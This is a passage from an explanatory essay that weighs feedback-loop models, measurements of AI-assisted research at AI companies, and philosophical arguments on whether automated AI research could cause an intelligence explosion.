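Another way to estimate *e*, the fractional increase in total research effort from one extra point of capability, is to compare that point with running more copies of the model. Older estimates put it at about 15% to 30% more copies. If AI agents account for only part of research spending, the effect on total effort is proportionally smaller. At 10% of spending, *e* would be 0.015 to 0.03. For *e* to reach 0.15, agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending, and perhaps all of it. Companies don't publish this share, and the estimates of what a point is worth predate today's agents.

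The return to research is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so widely. If research effort triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even the 9% figure would meet the condition. But OpenAI's rapidly growing use of agents suggests that research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

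The value of *c* is the best supported by data, but it depends on the assumption that better methods help as much as extra compute at every scale. Some methods have been found to help only in large models, which casts doubt on this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but changing one uncertain number is enough to reverse that conclusion.

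### Revenue and investment

The calculation so far holds compute fixed. In practice, better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips and training data to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the research loop. A research loop with a strength of 0.6 and a revenue loop with a strength of 0.5 would together exceed 1.

The revenue loop may be quite strong. In their model, training compute and algorithmic efficiency have the same effect on capability. If each extra point on the index led a company to increase its compute by about 15%, the loop would sustain itself even if AI did no research. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of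 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the essay covers. The best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so the 2025 growth works out to about 12% more revenue per point.

However, that overstates the loop's strength. Revenue also grows because people gradually learn about existing models and find uses for them. Investors, rather than customers, provide most of the money that AI companies spend, so an extra dollar of revenue does not lead to exactly one more dollar of spending on chips. Chip prices also rise substantially when the whole industry buys more, even though a single company's purchases have little effect on them.

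This loop is also slower than the software loop, because someone has to make the chips and build the data centers. Local opposition can block construction too. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

In another version of the loop, AI makes the whole economy richer, and the economy then invests more in AI. There is little sign of this so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

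### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) assumes instead that AI has already taken over all AI research. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. Whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. It accelerates if the return is above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency.

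Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates of this return, including those of Eth and Davidson:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several areas of software (Eth and Davidson) | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
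| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these estimates are slightly above 1, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a product of about 0.6 for today's feedback. Both results could be right, because doubling efficiency does not double research effort while people still do much of the work. Once AI can do all the work, the same return to research could be enough for acceleration.

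In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration. If the true return is 0.83, as in chess, progress with fixed compute would still slow down.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. If only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

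Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit progress. With the values Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labor could raise research output about 6-fold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If only capability improves, the company has no additional AI labor and has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

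Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After adjusting for the progress that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because the amount of work AI can do with the same compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of research staff has grown almost as fast.

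The uncertainty is very large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure depends on which input ranges one considers plausible, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast it is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

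The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could prevent acceleration even if both conditions hold. It also treats AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a more efficient worker, which could make it too pessimistic. The data also cover different periods, with staff figures going back to late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering only April 2024 to November 2025.

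### Losses, limits and other companies

Burtsev describes feedback with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. For AI, the number is

usable share × research gain ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make AI research 10% more productive, but only 60% of this benefit survives testing, review and training of the next model. If further improvements also become 5% harder to find, the reproduction number is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 5, or 1.2. If reviewers can't keep up and only 40% of the benefit survives, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. These numbers are invented, and Burtsev does not estimate the real ones.

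Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress in this model but does not change the reproduction number. AI could therefore improve very quickly even if that number is below 1, or slowly at first even if it is above 1.

Self-amplifying progress can also end. In Burtsev's illustrative scenario, difficulty rises as researchers near the limit of what their current approach can achieve. If the usable gain stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 1.5 falls to 1 a third of the way to that limit and to 0.75 halfway there. A major discovery, such as a new architecture, could raise the limit and restart the process.

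Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because each unit leads to 1.1 more across the two. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others (2026) apply similar mathematics to the whole economy, treating AI as one of several sectors that help each other improve. Estimates based on one company or sector can therefore miss part of the feedback.

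### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic's September figures, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude has taken over.

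OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use agents. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, however, because an agent may spend hours on something that a person would have finished quickly or skipped. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

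### Why lines of code mislead

Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but their research didn't necessarily move eight times as fast.

Writing code is only part of research. If it takes up half of a researcher's time, even an agent that writes code instantly can at most double the number of projects the researcher completes. An eightfold rise in code output would then mean that engineers were writing about four times as much code per project. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a similar argument to infer a much smaller gain in research from the eightfold figure, though some colleagues disagree.

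Much of that extra code may be of little use. When code took more work to write, engineers wrote what they needed most. Now they can also ask for a chart they will look at once or a tool that saves five minutes. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. AI's share of the code can also overstate how much it helps. If an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day, as before, and an agent adds 900 lines that nobody needs, AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineer has achieved nothing more.

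A commenter on another Redwood Research post points out that AI also changes which work a company chooses to do. This makes the fraction of work done by AI hard to compare over time, because agents may do most of the work on projects that nobody would have started without them.

### Measuring progress directly

A controlled trial would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could let developers use AI on some tasks but not on others and compare the times. An influential trial of this kind found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR tried to repeat the experiment but reported in February that the new results were unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long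 each task took.

METR then took a different approach and measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

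The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

If AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, as METR guesses, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. Progress in methods may therefore have sped up by more than the headline figure of 1.9 times. Suppose growing compute used to provide half of the progress and still provides the same amount. If total progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 1.9, the contribution from methods has gone from 0.5 to 1.4, nearly three times as much.

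Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether the speedup will compound

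Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI makes progress twice as fast as before. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a recent financial filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it.

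Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's results don't show whether it will compound. Anthropic was adding people and compute throughout the period, and when inputs are growing, a feedback product of only 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress in methods. The early stages of self-sustaining acceleration could also produce that doubling.

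The next few models should provide better evidence. If staff and compute keep growing at their current rates and the pace of progress levels off, the product is probably below 1. If the pace keeps rising from one model to the next, the product is more likely above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

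## Does human failure count as evidence about AI?

Measurements of AI progress cannot yet show whether the recent speedup will compound, so other evidence is useful. People are the only general intelligences known to have tried to improve themselves, and they have had little success enhancing healthy adults. How much this should lower expectations for the pace of AI self-improvement depends on why they failed.

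### Ted Chiang's question

The best-known case for doubt is Ted Chiang's 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which Olsen summarizes. Chiang argues that people with very high IQs don't know how to raise them further, or even how to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. If being highly intelligent doesn't mean knowing how to increase intelligence, a machine that reaches human intelligence may not know how to go further.

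The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligent people have tried hard to raise human intelligence.
2. They have had little success.
3. They failed because intelligence is hard to improve.
4. A machine as intelligent as a person would face the same difficulty.

Step 2 is right about healthy adults, though schooling and iodine have done much more for children. Step 1 is only partly true. Researchers have tested memory training in hundreds of samples, so its poor results count as a real failure. But the stimulants are medicines for other conditions, and nobody has tried to raise human intelligence by editing many genes. Drug companies also have little reason to look for a better pill, since regulators normally approve drugs to treat illnesses. OpenAI alone spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Probably nobody has spent a comparable amount to make healthy people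 more intelligent.

Step 3 leaves out the possibility that human enhancement may have failed because brains are hard to edit. A mechanic who can't open the hood will fail to improve a car's engine, but we learn almost nothing about engines from that failure. AI engineers don't understand their models very well either, but they can change the code and measure the result, as Karpathy's agent did.

Step 4 compares the wrong abilities. AI self-improvement requires knowledge of how to improve machines, not human brains. Engineers with ordinary brains already know enough to make each generation of models better than the last, and an AI that could do everything those engineers do would have at least as much of that knowledge.

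This answers Chiang's question, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would happen, because an AI that matched the engineers might only sustain the current pace of progress.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His argument relies more on a view of what intelligence is than on failed experiments. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

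Chollet first denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when we average its results over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems contain no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. A simple rule for predicting coin flips illustrates the point. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

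(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. The same rule works for a coin with any bias, and it does only slightly worse than guessing if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because they would also notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. Intelligence can therefore be more or less general even if nothing is perfectly general, and the theorem does not limit AI in any way that matters here.

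Chollet's second point is harder to dismiss. A mind develops through its body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone may achieve little. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. The research on schooling supports this view, as does the finding that gains from preschool tend to fade once the extra demands on children stop.

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience but sees no reason it should need decades of it. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the board game Go, played against itself for three days and became stronger than any human player. This shows that a machine can sometimes generate its own experience very quickly. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner. A system that has to choose a direction for research can't generate reliable feedback nearly so fast.

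Language models also start with much of human culture because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Chollet's point may explain why an isolated machine would struggle, but today's AI systems are not isolated.

Third, Chollet argues that if brains were the main source of problem-solving power, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to build the ability. Even geniuses therefore have much the same brain design as everyone else. This is also a good reply to Chiang, since a person with an IQ of 160 tells us little about a system with a different design.

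Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might speed up 50-fold. That guess already allows for large bottlenecks, since 95% of the extra speed would be wasted.

### What evolution achieved

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it turned ape brains into human brains. Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that improving a mind need not become drastically harder as the mind gets better.

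Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times. The change took around five million years, which is short by evolutionary standards, with no obvious slowdown. On one rough dating, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky admits that these markers are somewhat arbitrary.

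The brain's energy use provides another clue. If better thinking had stopped being useful, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as mutations let them do the same work with less energy, say 19% of the body's total instead of 20%. Over most of this period their brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky's most precise argument concerns how mutations spread. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 10,000:

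- An advantage of 1% gives the mutation a 2% chance and takes about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years.
- An advantage of 0.01% gives it a 0.02% chance and takes about 184,000 generations, or 4.6 million years.

If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, the process would soon have almost stopped.

One objection is that reproductive success is not the same as problem-solving ability. Yudkowsky concedes that if people competed for the most intelligent mates, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one. The benefits of bigger brains may also have leveled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Finally, we could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so we would see the same history here even if the process had failed on a million other planets.

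Vinding (2020) raises a different objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Language and the ability to build on earlier inventions most separate us from chimpanzees, and a species can go from lacking these abilities to having them only once. Better individual brains also explain only part of the difference, because early humans probably had the potential to learn modern science but lacked a culture that could teach it to them.

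Vinding adds that humans may be closer to the top than we assume. A beginner at chess has a rating of around 300, the best human rating is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. The range among humans is more than three times as large as the gap between the best human and perfect play. But this comparison may not apply outside chess, because even a perfect chess player can only win or draw, while there is no obvious limit on how good a scientific theory or a computer program can be.

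Yudkowsky takes the objection about one-time gains seriously, but doubts that humans have already crossed every important threshold. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. If they could copy whole skills from one mind to another, they might gain as much as they did from language. The gain might also be much smaller, because going from no shared knowledge to some could matter more than any later improvement.

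AI has already crossed this threshold, since a developer can copy a trained model exactly. We can't yet tell how much that helps, but evolution shows that a process without understanding can greatly improve a mind if it can change the mind's design, something human enhancement has almost never been able to do.

### Improvement through writing, science and tools

Chiang thinks humans do improve themselves recursively, but across a whole civilization rather than within one person. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries mostly agrees with this but disputes another assumption in Chiang's essay. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other technology. A modern engineer of ordinary intelligence has far more techne than the cleverest person of the Stone Age.

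This kind of improvement is real, and each gain helps produce the next. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on how Intel designs its chips with computers, which become more powerful as the chips get faster. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, instead of exploding. Vinding expects something similar for AI, because even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy would soon become the bottlenecks.

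People disagree about what the wider record predicts. Chollet thinks science advances at a linear pace, and physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but argues that science has been accelerating, because its results help produce more results. For example, physics makes better computers possible, and computer simulations then help physicists.

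Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly and blames bureaucracy. That explanation seems too convenient, because there were far more scientists after 1950, and we should expect steady progress if ideas were becoming harder to find at the same time. Over longer periods, though, Chollet's claim that progress is linear looks wrong. The world economy grew by well under 1% a year for most of history, but by about 3% to 4% in the late 20th century.

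One explanation is that better technology used to support more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. Tools have kept improving without any improvement in the brains that use them.

In a toy formula, the pace of research is the square root of the product of tool quality and the total amount of thinking, with both starting at 1. If only the tools become 100 times better, research goes 10 times as fast. If the amount of thinking also grows 100-fold, research goes 100 times as fast. AI could restore the old loop, because a company can make more AI researchers as long as it has the chips to run them.

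*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews economic models in which AI produces explosive growth, but calls the evidence on software research mixed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The collective record is therefore compatible with a large acceleration, at least until something other than thinking limits progress. Intel's history is weaker evidence against such an acceleration than it seems, because people still had to do much of the thinking at every step.

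### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most careful philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but thinks weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

In one model by Bostrom, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that fast growth in the past is not enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth slowed.

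Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but designed a computer, which the average person did not. This is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. The criticism is fair, and better evidence has to come from measuring the return to AI research.

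That return may fall as ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew 18-fold.

But progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. If each requires 2.5 times as much, progress slows, and the second doubling takes 15 months and the third about 19. Tadepalli's condition for an explosion already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

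Even in the first case, progress could not keep speeding up forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a true singularity, in which ability becomes infinite within a finite time, requires the time per generation to shrink so quickly that the total time for all generations stays finite. That could not happen if training each new model always took at least three months, though progress could still be extremely fast.

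Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. They are a strong argument against infinite speed, but even if AI could not speed up a tenth of the work, progress could still become up to ten times as fast, so a decade of progress would take a year. There are physical limits too, since transistors can't shrink much below the size of atoms. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so today's gigawatt data centers are probably far from those limits.

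Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in compute has typically brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to suggest a measure that has grown exponentially.

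METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, is now a reasonable candidate measure. On Anthropic's figures, it grew 180-fold in two years, while the compute used to train leading models grew about 25-fold. Better methods account for part of the difference. But a 12-hour task is not necessarily 180 times as hard as a four-minute one, and these tasks are mostly in software. The measure weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't show that general intelligence has grown 180-fold.

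Together, Thorstad's reasons make infinite or permanently accelerating growth look very unlikely. They have much less bearing on whether AI could, for a few years, improve several times as fast as it does today.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then helps with research, and finally does research without human direction. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

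The interviewed researchers disagreed more about what would happen next. Sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical constraints. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. This fits the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues later found in AI agents.

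Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen the fastest progress firsthand, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards skepticism, and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot.

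The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher, working alone, developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the participants' positions. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why experts disagree than of how many hold each view. They are also more than a year old. Some participants were describing systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two, and the best models can now handle much longer ones.

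### How far to lower expectations

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the human record should count. It starts with even odds between the view that intelligence is hard to improve in any system and the view that brains are hard to improve mainly because nobody can edit them.

Disappointing results in humans had a probability of perhaps 95% if the first view is right, and perhaps 80% if the second is right. They should therefore raise the probability of the first view from 50% to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or 54%. If researchers had instead spent decades freely editing, copying and testing brains, and had still failed, that result might have had a probability of only 10% under the second view. The probability of the first view would then rise to about 90%.

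The human record should therefore lower expectations of rapid AI self-improvement only a little if poor access explains most of the failure. It should count for more if the brain is already close to the best possible design and AI systems will soon reach a similar limit, though the large yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency suggest that they haven't reached it yet. It should also count for more if the next big advances need a new architecture that researchers can test only in very large models, because AI developers would then face a milder version of the slow trials that hold back human enhancement.

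Human experiments provide almost no evidence about compounding, so we can't use failed drugs and memory games to estimate how strong the feedback is in AI research.
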